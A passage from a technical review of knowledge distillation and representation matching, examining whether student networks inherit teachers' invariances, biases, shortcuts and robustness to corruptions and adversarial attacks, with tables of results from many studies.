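### Why ordinary inputs reveal so much

A student can learn how its teacher treats recoloured photographs without being trained on any, and Ojha and colleagues explain this geometrically. A label only shows which side of the correct boundary an input belongs on, whereas the teacher's probabilities also reflect how far the input is from the teacher's own boundary. Enough of these distances determine where the teacher's boundary is.

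They prove this for a linear classifier that gives each input x the score w·x + b and classifies x by the sign of that score. Correct labels impose only inequalities on w and b, which usually have many solutions. Matching the teacher's score on an input imposes an equation, so if each input consists of m numbers, m + 1 suitably independent inputs leave only one solution, the teacher's own w and b.

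Suppose each input has a shape value s and a colour value c, and the teacher's score is simply s. The training inputs (s, c) are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, −1). A student that uses only colour gets all three labels right. But a student that matches the teacher's scores must satisfy

w_s + w_c + b = 1

2w_s + w_c + b = 2

−w_s − w_c + b = −1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w_s = 1. Adding the first and third gives b = 0, so w_c = 0. The student learns to ignore colour, although no two of its training inputs differ only in colour.

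The digit experiment doesn't meet the conditions of this proof. A colour image of 28 × 28 pixels contains 2,352 numbers, but in a grey image the red, green and blue values at each pixel are equal, so only 784 numbers can vary independently. Matching a linear teacher on grey images would reveal only the sum of its three colour weights at each pixel. The student could match the teacher exactly on every grey digit and still respond differently to coloured ones.

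The nonlinear students nevertheless did much better on coloured digits, so something else must have helped. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the teacher had learned features, such as shape, that work in every version of the digits. Matching the teacher on grey digits could then have led the student to learn similar features, even though the grey images alone didn't require them.

### From transformers to convolutional students

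Habits transferred poorly from transformer teachers to convolutional students. A transformer lets distant parts of an image influence each other from its early layers, whereas a convolutional layer combines only nearby positions. Adversarial images made to fool a vision transformer fooled the independent ResNet-18 22% of the time and the distilled ones 22% to 23% of the time. The transformer chose shape over texture 61.5% of the time, but its students' rate stayed between 20% and 22%. When the teacher was a Swin transformer, the students' colour invariance improved by at most two points.

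Ojha and colleagues attribute this to the different ways in which the two designs tend to solve a task. They compared layers with CKA on 100 photographs. Output distillation between two ResNets made corresponding hidden layers more similar, and did so more than the hint loss. With a Swin teacher, the hidden layers remained dissimilar and only the outputs moved closer. The student had apparently learned to approximate the teacher's outputs by different means, which need not give the same result on altered images. (A sample of 100 is small for CKA, but the comparison with an independent student helps, because both students have layers of the same width.)

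A weak distillation setting is an unlikely explanation, at least for output distillation. The output loss had a lower weight with the VGG-19 teacher (0.1) than with the vision transformer (0.2), yet the VGG-19 teacher's adversarial images fooled its ResNet-18 student 43% of the time, compared with 36% for the independent ResNet-18.

Subliminal learning has a similar limit when the teacher and student are different models. Blank and colleagues trained a Qwen student on number sequences from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat in 1.2% of its answers, compared with a normal rate of 2.0%. The student learned from generated numbers, so the result doesn't show whether a representation loss would transfer the preference better.

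### A pre-registered test

Anyone who measures enough habits will find a few that seem to transfer. Abbasi guarded against this by pre-registering the hypotheses and analysis for the study of encrypted-traffic classifiers described in the opening section before computing any test results. Abbasi tested ten hypotheses on 18 periods over 35 weeks and corrected for the number of tests. The student had 101,000 parameters and each teacher had more than ten million.

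Two hypotheses held up. One was that a student's unfamiliarity scores shift slightly towards its own teacher's at T = 4, as described above. The other was that a teacher could pass on overconfidence it had acquired from a feature the student never saw.

To test this second hypothesis, Abbasi gave some teachers an extra input that, in 90% or 100% of training examples, identified the group of about 13 classes containing the correct one. For other teachers, this input was random. The students learned from the teachers' probabilities without this input. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.0086 higher for students whose teachers had the informative input.

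Of the other eight hypotheses, five had no support and three had results in the opposite direction. For example, Abbasi expected distillation to make students rely more on the extra input when they could see it. When the input was 90% reliable, changing it to a wrong value lowered the teacher's classification score by 0.10, the independent student's by 0.19 and the distilled student's by 0.20. Both students relied on it about twice as much as the teacher did, so their small size mattered much more than distillation.

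After seeing these results, Abbasi added several exploratory comparisons. In one, the two teachers differed only in their random seeds, but each student's scores still shifted towards its own teacher, by 0.022 and 0.019. The shift was zero when a student trained only on its teacher's top answers, so the information was in the teacher's probabilities, not its decisions. A student of a transformer teacher also shifted towards its teacher, by 0.043 relative to the convolutional ensemble, although part of this shift may arise because different architectures are easier to tell apart than similar ones.

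At T = 4, the ensemble's student was worse than the independent student at detecting unfamiliar services that resembled familiar ones, with a detection score of 0.788 compared with 0.846. The teacher scored 0.805, and Abbasi calls this inheriting the teacher's weakness. But a student trained without a teacher, using label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to the others, scored only 0.795. Soft targets of any kind may therefore cause most of this weakness.

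### Matching similarities instead of outputs

The opening section compared two of Abbasi's students, both taught by a single member of the ensemble. One matched the teacher's similarities, using the similarity-preserving loss, and the other matched its outputs. The first student's accuracy was 94.1%, the same as the independent student's. The table adds a second detector that uses hidden features, and shows each student's gain over the independent one.

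| Detector | Student matched outputs | Student matched similarities |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | +0.078 | +0.014 |
| Distance to the tenth-nearest training example | +0.027 | +0.018 |

With detectors that use the logits, the order was reversed, and the student that matched similarities beat the one that matched outputs by about 0.03, mostly because matching outputs had made logit-based detection worse.

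Abbasi explains the Mahalanobis result by what a Gram matrix leaves open. It constrains how similar inputs are to one another, but not where each class lies in the feature space, and the detector measures distances to class averages. In detail, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a representation x to a class average μ is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where Σ records how much the features vary in each direction within the classes. Rotation can't be what goes wrong here, because each network has its own detector. If the student's features rotate, μ and Σ rotate with them and every distance stays the same.

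Differences in scale between classes remain a possible explanation, since the similarity-preserving loss normalises each row of the Gram matrix. Directions with little variation are another. Mahalanobis distance divides by Σ, which gives these directions as much influence as those with a lot of variation, but they barely affect a Gram matrix. The nearest-neighbour detector doesn't rescale directions, and with it the similarity student got two-thirds of the gain from matching outputs, compared with less than a fifth with Mahalanobis distance. This fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

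It is also unclear how much of the output-distilled student's advantage came from the teacher. In the main experiments, label smoothing improved Mahalanobis detection by 0.011 more than output distillation did. The similarity student may therefore have lacked a benefit of soft targets rather than a habit of this teacher. A better test would be whether the similarity student's scores shifted towards its own teacher's, but Abbasi doesn't report this.

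The biggest caveat is still that the similarity loss's weight of 100 was untuned and probably very low. With batches of 1,024 examples and the standard normalisation, the limit given earlier implies that the weighted loss stayed below 0.4, whereas Tung and Mori's original settings allow values up to about 94.

### Biases, shortcuts and noise

A student can also pick up its teacher's unfair habits. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to classify gender from faces, leaving one racial group out of its training data. A student trained without the teacher, on a different mix of faces, was about equally accurate for every group. Output distillation improved the student's overall accuracy, but accuracy rose less for the group missing from the teacher's data than for the others, which made the student less fair. They didn't repeat this with a hint or contrastive loss.

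A student trained to match its teacher's hidden layers can also learn faults unrelated to the task. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes a vision model that learns to reproduce the features of several larger ones. Those features contain noise at fixed positions, such as "holes" along the border of the image. With a squared-error loss, the student learns to reproduce this noise too. Some of it ends up in the projection used for matching, and some in the student's own features. The remedy is to shift images during training so that the student can't predict exactly where it will be compared with its teachers.

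Distilling from a teacher's hidden layers can also help keep the student from learning a shortcut. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added noise or a small square to chest X-rays in the student's training data so that the mark perfectly predicted a collapsed lung. They trained the teacher on a smaller set without these marks. They attached a small classifier, called a probe, to each of many layers in both networks and trained the student to match the teacher's probe predictions as well as its final ones. The loss therefore compares class probabilities at hidden layers rather than activations.

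They measured bias as the difference in detection rates between patients whose X-rays fitted the misleading pattern and patients whose X-rays contradicted it.

| Added mark | Final output only | Five hidden layers as well | Hidden layers, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Square in a random place | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

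The last column comes from a control in which every probe had to give both answers equal probability. It removed most of the bias without a teacher, so a large part of the benefit probably comes from preventing early layers from becoming too confident. The teacher still helped the student detect the disease. Students scored 0.69 to 0.76 with a teacher and 0.64 to 0.68 in the control, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The comparison with final outputs is also uneven, because each matched layer adds a loss term of equal weight, so matching more layers strengthens distillation as a whole.

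The protection was weaker when the teacher's own training data contained the shortcut. With noise or the fixed square, the student was already noticeably biased when the mark appeared in just 5% of the teacher's X-rays of collapsed lungs, while with the randomly placed square, even 15% made little difference. But Boland and colleagues' students also had the shortcut in their own data, so they may have learned it there once the teacher no longer counteracted it.

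A teacher's early habits might also be harmful. Networks often rely on texture and background at first and on shape later. In *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, Raza, Tariq and Son (2026) tested a method in which students imitate an unfinished version of the teacher. On five of six pairs, these students made more errors on corrupted images than ordinary distilled students did, which the researchers attribute to the early teacher's texture habits. But the method often lowered accuracy on clean images too, so the students may simply have been worse in general. With one pair, clean accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 73.3% for an independent student.

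A good habit can fail to transfer even when the student learns from the teacher's outputs. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) distilled language and image models trained with methods that reduce reliance on misleading cues, then compared the students with models trained by the same methods without a teacher. Distillation improved accuracy on familiar data but made almost no difference on test examples where the cues mislead, so the accuracy gap between the two kinds of data widened. The students' middle and late layers, compared with the teachers' using CKA, were also less similar on the test examples with misleading cues than on familiar ones.

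## Does robustness to unfamiliar inputs come with the match?

Robustness sometimes comes with the match, even if the student sees no unfamiliar inputs in training. In one study, students that matched a robust teacher on clean photographs became better at classifying blurred and noisy ones. In another, a robot-control model matched some of the best-known vision networks and became much worse at handling changes in lighting and texture.

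### Matching a robust teacher on clean images

The most favourable result comes from Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*. They trained teachers on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. The students first learned to classify clean photographs from a different and harder dataset. They then trained further on the same clean photographs with the loss

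L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · (1 − CKA)

where L_task is the label loss and CKA compares one hidden layer of the student with one of the teacher. (The printed formula for CKA contains the squared-norm mistake mentioned earlier, but the code presumably doesn't.)

At this stage, the teacher processes only the student's clean images, so it needs no corrupted ones. The two networks can also have different classes, because a Gram matrix contains no class labels. For example, a teacher trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 can guide a student that is learning the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Layers between the middle and the end of the network worked best, and moving a few layers away made little difference.

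The table shows accuracy on a mixture of clean test images and images with four other kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Student | Teacher's data → student's data | No teacher | Hint loss | Retrained teacher | CKA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 51.31 | 51.53 | 52.21 | 54.77 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 → TinyImageNet | 20.74 | 21.27 | 20.52 | 24.11 |
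| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100 → TinyImageNet | 20.74 | 21.26 | 23.18 | 25.03 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 52.03 | 52.20 | 55.42 | 57.39 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 → TinyImageNet | 20.56 | 20.92 | 22.17 | 23.60 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 → TinyImageNet | 20.56 | 20.71 | 24.48 | 24.49 |
| DenseNet169 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 54.51 | 54.92 | 56.92 | 59.04 |
| DenseNet169 | CIFAR-10 → TinyImageNet | 22.59 | 22.68 | 24.14 | 25.25 |
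| DenseNet169 | CIFAR-100 → TinyImageNet | 22.59 | 22.75 | 26.14 | 27.46 |

The CKA loss raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.4 points over the independent student. To put these gains in context, Pogoncheff and Beyeler also trained students directly on corrupted images and used their accuracy as a ceiling:

share of gap recovered = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (ceiling − accuracy before)

On average, the CKA loss recovered 32.6% of the gap from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, 23.4% from CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet and 16.2% from CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet. So matching the teacher's representations did not give students most of the robustness they could have learned from corrupted images. The four test corruptions also resemble some of the 15 in the teacher's training data. Gaussian blur, for example, resembles defocus blur, so the test doesn't show how the students would handle a new kind of corruption.

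The strongest baseline overall, "retrained teacher", retrains the robust teacher on the student's data and penalises changes to the layer before the readout. This is also a form of representation matching, except that the student starts as a copy of its teacher. With ResNet18 and CIFAR-100 as the teacher's data, it practically tied with the CKA loss, at 24.48% and 24.49%. The abstract reports an improvement of "up to 16%" over the next best method, but the largest lead in the table is 2.8 points. The 16 probably refers to the share of the gap recovered from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, where the baseline recovered 16.2%.

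Greater robustness also came with lower accuracy on clean images, which fell by 2.0 to 3.9 points in the students trained with the CKA loss. The ResNet18 student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 75.96% to 73.92%, while the retrained teacher scored 75.99%.

### Why the hint loss did so little

Pogoncheff and Beyeler tuned the weight of the hint loss and used the same teachers and layers as for CKA, but the hint students hardly improved on the independent student. This at least shows that the gains from CKA didn't come from the extra training, which the hint students also had.

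Pogoncheff and Beyeler conclude that a representation's structure carries more general information about behaviour than its activation values do. A narrower explanation is that the two losses differ in how they treat student features that the teacher lacks. The hint loss requires only that some projection of the student's layer predicts the teacher's. A student that already classifies clean images can add a few robust features for the projection to use and keep all its fragile ones. CKA compares the whole layer, so large features that the teacher lacks lower the score, and the student has to shrink them. If this is right, a hint loss with no projection, or one that also predicted the student's features from the teacher's, should do better, but they tried neither.

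### Choosing a teacher for its robustness

The main experiment compared students with and without a robust teacher, but it didn't include students of an ordinary teacher, so it covers only half of the inheritance test. A second experiment partly fills this gap. Pogoncheff and Beyeler trained 144 teachers with four architectures on three datasets, giving each a random selection of corruptions to learn from. Each teacher then guided a ResNet50 student on each of the three datasets, for a total of 432 teacher-student pairs.

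They tried to predict the student's accuracy on corrupted images from three measurements of the teacher's representation. The first was how well a linear classifier on that representation could recognise the student's classes. The second was how often that classifier was right where a similar one on the student's representation was wrong. The third, which they call behavioural relevance, was how well individual units still indicate the class when images are corrupted. To compute it, they correlated each unit's activation on corrupted images with whether the image belonged to a given class, and repeated this for every class. They took the 90th percentile over classes, since a good unit may indicate only a few of them, and then the median over units.

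Together, the three measurements explained 73.6% of the variance for CIFAR-10 students, 85.5% for CIFAR-100 and 81.8% for TinyImageNet. Behavioural relevance alone explained more than half in each case. A student's robustness therefore varies with its teacher's, as the inheritance test requires. However, some of the explained variance may only reflect the difference between AlexNet, an old and much weaker design whose teachers often failed to help at all, and the other three. Calculating behavioural relevance also requires labelled, corrupted images from the student's own dataset, and anyone who has those could train the student on them directly.

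The teacher's size mattered less than its robustness. A small MobileNetV2 teacher trained on CIFAR-10 raised the TinyImageNet score of a ResNet-152 student 25 times its size from 24.4% to 28.6%.

Pogoncheff and Beyeler also added the CKA loss to output distillation from a small GPT-2 language model to larger ones, on three sets of questions. The results are too noisy to interpret. On science questions with the medium-sized student, for example, adding the loss lowered the share of the gap recovered from 33% to 0% in one run and raised it from 0% to 28% in another.

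### Robot policies and fourteen teachers

In the experiments with corrupted photographs, the teachers had been trained for the trait the students were meant to acquire. But engineers often choose a teacher because it is good in general. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

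Their main student was π0.5, a large pretrained policy. They used 16 simulated two-armed tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening a laptop, with 50 expert demonstrations of each. They trained the student to copy the expert's movements and to match a frozen teacher's features at one middle layer. For the matching, they used a hint loss that compares the directions of the features instead of the distance between them. A small learned network projected the student's features for each image patch, and the loss was one minus the cosine similarity between these projected features and the teacher's features for the same patch.

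Zhang and colleagues then tested each policy 800 times in scenes like those in training and 800 times in scenes with distracting objects, random textures and random lighting. The table shows ten of the fifteen conditions. The behavioural score in the second column is explained below.

| Teacher | Behavioural score, changed scenes | Success, familiar scenes | Success, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
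| None | 0.497 (student's own) | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| π0.5 trained on changed scenes | 0.669 | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| π0 trained on familiar scenes | 0.636 | 82.9% | 49.0% |
| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 0.457 | 81.9% | 36.4% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and captions | 0.407 | 78.1% | 36.1% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, trained mainly on video | 0.401 | 84.3% | 33.3% |
| VGGT, trained on 3D geometry | 0.378 | 83.9% | 47.8% |
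| DA3, trained on depth | 0.317 | 80.4% | 42.8% |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches | 0.133 | 81.0% | 19.1% |
| Vision transformer with random weights | 0.080 | 81.3% | 7.1% |

None of the eleven off-the-shelf vision networks raised success in familiar scenes by more than one point, and with 800 attempts a difference that small could easily be due to chance. All eleven lowered success in changed scenes, by 10 to 39 points.

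A short training run would not have shown this. With VGGT as the teacher, the student was 5.25 points ahead of the unaligned policy in familiar scenes after 5,000 training steps. The lead was gone by 25,000 steps, and after 50,000 the student was 12.88 points behind in changed scenes. Most of its failures were badly positioned grasps, although people use a 3D teacher to improve a robot's sense of position.

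### The behavioural structure metric

Zhang and colleagues first tried two measurements that predict which teachers work well for image generators. One was how well a linear classifier on the teacher's features recognises ordinary photographs, and the other was how much more similar nearby patches are than distant ones. Across the 14 teachers, neither correlated with success in changed scenes to a statistically significant degree (0.17 and −0.52).

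The proposed behavioural structure metric measures whether situations that the teacher represents similarly call for similar movements. It uses 100 moments from each task's expert demonstrations.

The metric first finds each moment's neighbours. It averages the teacher's features over the patches of each camera image, scales each average to length 1 and joins the results for the three cameras. The neighbours of moment i are the ten other moments from the same task whose joined features have the highest cosine similarity with its own.

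The second step compares what the expert did next. Each time step has 14 numbers, for the six joints and the gripper of each arm. With the joint positions measured from the current moment and every number rescaled to a common range, the distance between moments i and j over the next 50 steps is

d(i, j) = √[ (1 / (14 · 50)) · Σₙ Σₘ (aᵢₙₘ − aⱼₙₘ)² ]

where aᵢₙₘ is number m at step n after moment i.

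The third step compares the neighbours with random moments from the same task:

score = 1 − average over i of [ mean d(i, j) over the ten neighbours / mean d(i, j) over all other moments ]

If the expert's movements after the neighbours differ by 0.2 on average, and those after random moments differ by 0.5, the moment contributes 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A score near 0 means the teacher's measure of similarity is no better than chance for choosing movements.

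This score correlated at 0.87 with the student's success in changed scenes. The correlation stayed between 0.82 and 0.89 when Zhang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours and the number of steps. In familiar scenes, the correlation was 0.49 and not statistically significant, but success there varied little from teacher to teacher.

The 0.87 correlation depends heavily on the extremes. Recalculating it from the published figures gives about 0.74 for the eleven off-the-shelf networks alone, and almost exactly zero once MAE and VC-1, the two with the lowest scores, are removed. The metric can therefore identify a very bad teacher, but it doesn't rank the plausible ones. DINOv2 has the highest score of the eleven, yet students of VGGT, SAM3, DA3 and DINO-Video all did better than its students in changed scenes.

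### The one teacher that helped

The only teacher that helped π0.5 was another copy of π0.5, trained on 8,800 demonstrations that included changed scenes. It raised the student's success rate in changed scenes from 58.1% to 83.1%, although the student trained only on familiar scenes. The gain was much larger than in the experiments with corrupted photographs, where the student also matched a robust teacher on ordinary inputs.

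A high behavioural score can't be the whole reason. The π0 teacher, trained only on familiar scenes, scored 0.636, well above the student's own 0.497, but lowered the student's success by 9 points. Unlike π0, the successful policy teacher had seen changed scenes and came from the same pretrained model as the student. This shared origin probably gave the matched layers similar coordinates from the start, and in subliminal learning, a shared start greatly increased what the student picked up. Testing a π0.5 teacher trained only on familiar scenes would separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

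### Why the same teacher can help or hurt

Zhang and colleagues also matched four different students to DINOv2, whose behavioural score was 0.509 when averaged over familiar and changed scenes.

| Student | Student's own score | Success without a teacher | Change with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.314 | 17.5% | +8.25 points |
| SmolVLA | 0.459 | 31.6% | +4.31 points |
| π0 | 0.522 | 46.6% | −4.69 points |
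| π0.5 | 0.544 | 71.1% | −11.94 points |

Their explanation is that matching makes the student group situations more as the teacher does. OpenVLA-OFT improves because DINOv2 groups situations by the required movement better than OpenVLA-OFT does. π0.5 already does this better than DINOv2, so matching replaces useful distinctions with worse ones. For example, a general vision network may represent two images almost identically even though the block has moved a few centimetres and the gripper must approach it differently.

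The teacher helps students that score lower than it does and harms those that score higher, as this account predicts. But the students rank in the same order by score as by success without a teacher. Four students are too few to show whether the behavioural score itself matters or whether weak policies have more to gain from any sensible vision network. One result suggests that the score matters. For OpenVLA-OFT, DA3 scored only 0.026 higher than the student and added 2.19 points, much less than DINOv2 did.

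If the student can overtake its teacher, matching should stop once it does. SmolVLA's score rose from 0.46 to 0.56 in the first 5,000 steps, passing DINOv2's 0.51. Turning off the matching loss after 10,000 of 30,000 steps gave an average success rate of 36.2%, compared with 35.9% for matching throughout and 31.6% for no matching. On a real robot, the policy with early stopping succeeded in 22 of 60 attempts and the policy trained without matching in 18, a difference too small to confirm the improvement.

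Changing the loss was no substitute for a better teacher. With VGGT and π0.5, Zhang and colleagues tried matching patches, attention maps, ten layers at once, and a single average per camera, but none of these improved on the unaligned policy. In changed scenes, matching the average per camera lowered performance by only 0.88 points, compared with 10 to 18 for the others, presumably because it constrained the student least.

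### Robustness to attacks

Adversarial images are a harder test than blur or new textures, because an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm. The standard defence is adversarial training, which generates these images throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It is slow, so a way to pass its benefits to a student through clean images would save a lot of computation.

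Output distillation clearly passed the inheritance test for robustness in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019). An adversarially trained ResNet18 teacher classified 44.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. A small MobileNetV2 trained only to match its outputs on clean images got 38.2% right, while the student of an ordinary ResNet18 got none right.

The transfer of robustness was also fragile. Two larger teachers were more robust than the ResNet18, but their students got only 5.5% and 21.7% right. On CIFAR-100, a teacher that scored 28.4% produced a student that scored 1.3%. Giving the labels 5% of the weight in the loss reduced the successful student's score from 38.2% to 9.7%.

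*Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) matched the layer before the readout instead. Its loss compares the directions of the student's and teacher's representations by cosine similarity, on clean images only, and adds a very small label loss to train the readout. The table shows results for a ResNet50 student on CIFAR-10.

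| Training | Teacher | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | 83.0% | 48.5% |
| Teacher's outputs | VGG11 | 80.1% | 20.9% |
| Teacher's outputs | ResNet18 | 83.7% | 2.8% |
| Layer before the readout | VGG11 | 78.5% | 47.2% |
| Layer before the readout | ResNet18 | 80.8% | 46.2% |

Here representation matching clearly beat output distillation. Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that an accurate teacher's outputs are close to the labels and so carry little information about the features that produced them. The matched layer has 512 numbers per image, compared with ten in the output, and only the readout comes after it.

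Vaishnavi and colleagues also question the earlier success with matching outputs. Goldblum and colleagues trained their students at a temperature of 30 but attacked them at a temperature of 1. The temperature divides the scores, so at T = 30 a difference of 60 between two classes shrinks to 2, which is a moderate preference. At T = 1 the difference stays at 60, and the lower-scoring class gets a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. The gradient that guides the attack almost vanishes, so the attack fails even if the network is easy to fool. When Vaishnavi and colleagues repeated the experiment and attacked at T = 30, the students' apparent robustness dropped considerably.

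This probably doesn't explain all of the original result. Goldblum and colleagues also trained a student at T = 1, which shouldn't produce such large scores, and it still classified 35.4% of attacked images correctly. The two studies used different networks and kinds of attack, so both results may hold for the students tested.

### Which inputs the match covers

A match on clean images constrains robustness only indirectly. If a small change δ is added to image x, the student's representation becomes approximately

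h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + J(x) · δ

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the representation with respect to the pixels. The loss compares h(x) with the teacher's representation but never uses J(x), which determines how much an attack can achieve. (A later section covers losses that match derivatives.) The student's J may still come to resemble the teacher's if matching many clean images leads it to the same robust features. More varied clean images should help, and they did: random crops and flips raised the robustness of Goldblum and colleagues' output-distilled student from 32% to 38%.

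Their main method attacks the student during training and compares the student's output on the perturbed input x + δ with the teacher's output on the clean x. Together with their other experiments, it shows how much the student's robustness depends on the training inputs and how much on the teacher. All these students are MobileNetV2 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Teacher | Match on clean images | Match on attacked images |
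|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Robust ResNet18 | 38.2% | 50.2% |

When the student trained on clean images, all its robustness came from the teacher. When it trained on attacked images, most came from the inputs, since it reached 44.6% even with a teacher that had no robustness. A robust teacher added 5.6 points. Adversarial training with labels instead of a teacher gave the same student 46.9%, slightly better than with the non-robust teacher but worse than with the robust one.

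Coverage mattered in the same way for Han's language models, which matched their teacher far less well on text from outside the training domain.

The match itself doesn't have to cover the attacked inputs if another loss does. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, worked with networks that come with a certificate for many images, which is a proof that no change of a given size can alter the answer. The usual training for such networks uses mathematical bounds on everything an attacker could do, and it costs a lot of ordinary accuracy. De Palma added a loss based on

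max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h_T(x)‖²

where h and h_T are the student's and the teacher's representations before the readout, and x′ is any permitted alteration of x. Since nobody can calculate this maximum efficiently, the method mixes a value from an actual attack, which is too low, with a bound that is too high.

The gains were modest but consistent across six runs. On CIFAR-10, with small permitted changes to the images, ordinary accuracy rose from 79.8% to 81.6%, accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 70.6%, and the share of images both classified correctly and certified from 63.5% to 64.4%. When the permitted changes were four times as large, only ordinary accuracy clearly improved.

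In single runs with the smaller changes, certified accuracy was 64.6% with the full loss, 64.5% with plain squared error on clean images, 63.7% with a loss on outputs and 63.5% with no teacher. Matching on the altered images too therefore added almost nothing, because the certified training already covered them. The teacher's robustness did matter, since a student with an ordinary teacher had lower certified accuracy than one with no teacher.

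Matching the teacher's representations passed on some of its accuracy and resistance to attack, but the student's certified robustness came from the other loss. On the first 500 test images, the teacher's certified accuracy was 1.2% and the student's was 64.4%.

### When the student can't learn what the teacher knows

A robust teacher can also rely on features that are too difficult for its student. Vaishnavi and colleagues found that their method worked much less well when the student was simpler than the teacher. With a robust ResNet50 as the teacher, a ResNet50 student classified 47.5% of attacked images correctly, a ResNet18 40.6%, and a VGG11 only 23.7%. On a set of larger photographs, an AlexNet student of a ResNet50 reached 51.7%, while an AlexNet trained adversarially reached 75.2%.

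In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) examine a similar problem in output distillation on attacked images, where a more robust teacher often produces a less robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) also reports that some of the most robust teachers produce poor students.

Lee and Chung used six methods to train 60 networks of each student design, then counted the training images that all 60 got wrong under attack, even when each network was at its most robust point. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, MobileNetV2 networks all failed on 8,979, ResNet18 networks on 5,217, and networks of a much larger design on 1,559. Most of the images that the small students got wrong are therefore learnable in principle, though not by a small student.

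The teacher's predictions on these images matter. When the loss contains no labels, the gradient for a class score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Suppose there are two classes and the student has no useful feature for an image, so it gives each class 0.5. If the teacher also gives each class 0.5, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability near 1, the gradient for that class is about −0.5, and training keeps pushing its score up. The student can raise it only by memorising accidental details of the image, which an attacker can then exploit. Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer network that can't represent one of the teacher's features.

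They then compared two real teachers, using five distillation methods and ResNet18-sized students. The students' accuracy under attack averaged 40.7% with a teacher that was confident on the unlearnable images and 50.6% with one that was uncertain on them. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Two teachers can differ in many ways besides confidence. But across a larger collection of robust networks, a teacher's uncertainty on these images was also associated with more robust students, while its own robustness was associated with less robust ones.

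Lee and Chung studied only outputs, and a hidden representation has no direct equivalent of an unsure answer. A hint loss trains the student to reproduce the teacher's features on every image, including those it can't learn robustly. It is not known whether this also leads small students to memorise accidental details. If it does, that could explain why Vaishnavi and colleagues' simpler students did so badly.

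## How much of the benefit comes from what the teacher has learned?

A student can improve under a distillation loss without learning anything its teacher had learned, as the control without a teacher showed in Boland and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. To measure how much the teacher's learning matters, researchers can repeat the matching with an untrained teacher, which still has its random starting weights.

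At least four things could explain a student's gain, and different controls isolate them.

| Explanation | What the student gets | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned content | Features that the teacher acquired in training | A trained teacher helps more than an untrained one of the same design |
| Architectural prior | A tendency built into the teacher's design | Untrained teachers of different designs produce students with different habits |
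| Better optimisation | Weights from which ordinary training works better | The gain survives when matching stops early |
| General regularisation | A constraint that almost any target would supply | The gain survives when the teacher sees noise or the wrong inputs |

The explanations can overlap. An architectural prior, for example, might help by giving the student a better starting point.

### What an untrained network has to offer

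An untrained classifier's answers are no better than guesses, but its representations still reflect its design. Suppose three images are each a row of four pixels: A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0, 0) and C = (1, 1, 0, 0). A simple convolutional network multiplies every pixel by the same random weight w and averages the results. A and B both become w/4, and C becomes w/2. Whatever w is, the network represents A and B identically, even though they have no bright pixel in common.

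A fully connected network has a separate weight for each pixel, so it would normally represent A and B differently. If it learns to match the convolutional network's Gram matrix, it learns to ignore position, and neither network has seen a label. (Real convolutional networks discard position only gradually, so the effect is weaker in their early layers.)

Untrained transformers have useful structure too. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only a transformer's input and output mappings and left everything between them random. The model could still add decimal numbers and check whether parentheses balance.

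### Guidance

Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, used representation matching to help networks that usually train badly on a task. They call the method guidance. Its loss is

L = L_task + Σᵢ [1 − CKA(Sᵢ, Tᵢ)]

where Sᵢ and Tᵢ are the representations in the i-th pair of student and teacher layers. They spread the teacher's layers evenly over the student's, so each layer of an 18-layer teacher guides every second or third layer of a 50-layer student. Using more pairs worked better. The terms have no weights, however, so adding pairs also makes matching count for more relative to the labels.

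The table shows their main results, averaged over five runs. For photographs, the score is the share of images for which the student ranked the correct class in its top five. A recurrent network, unlike a transformer, reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. The parity task is to say whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones.

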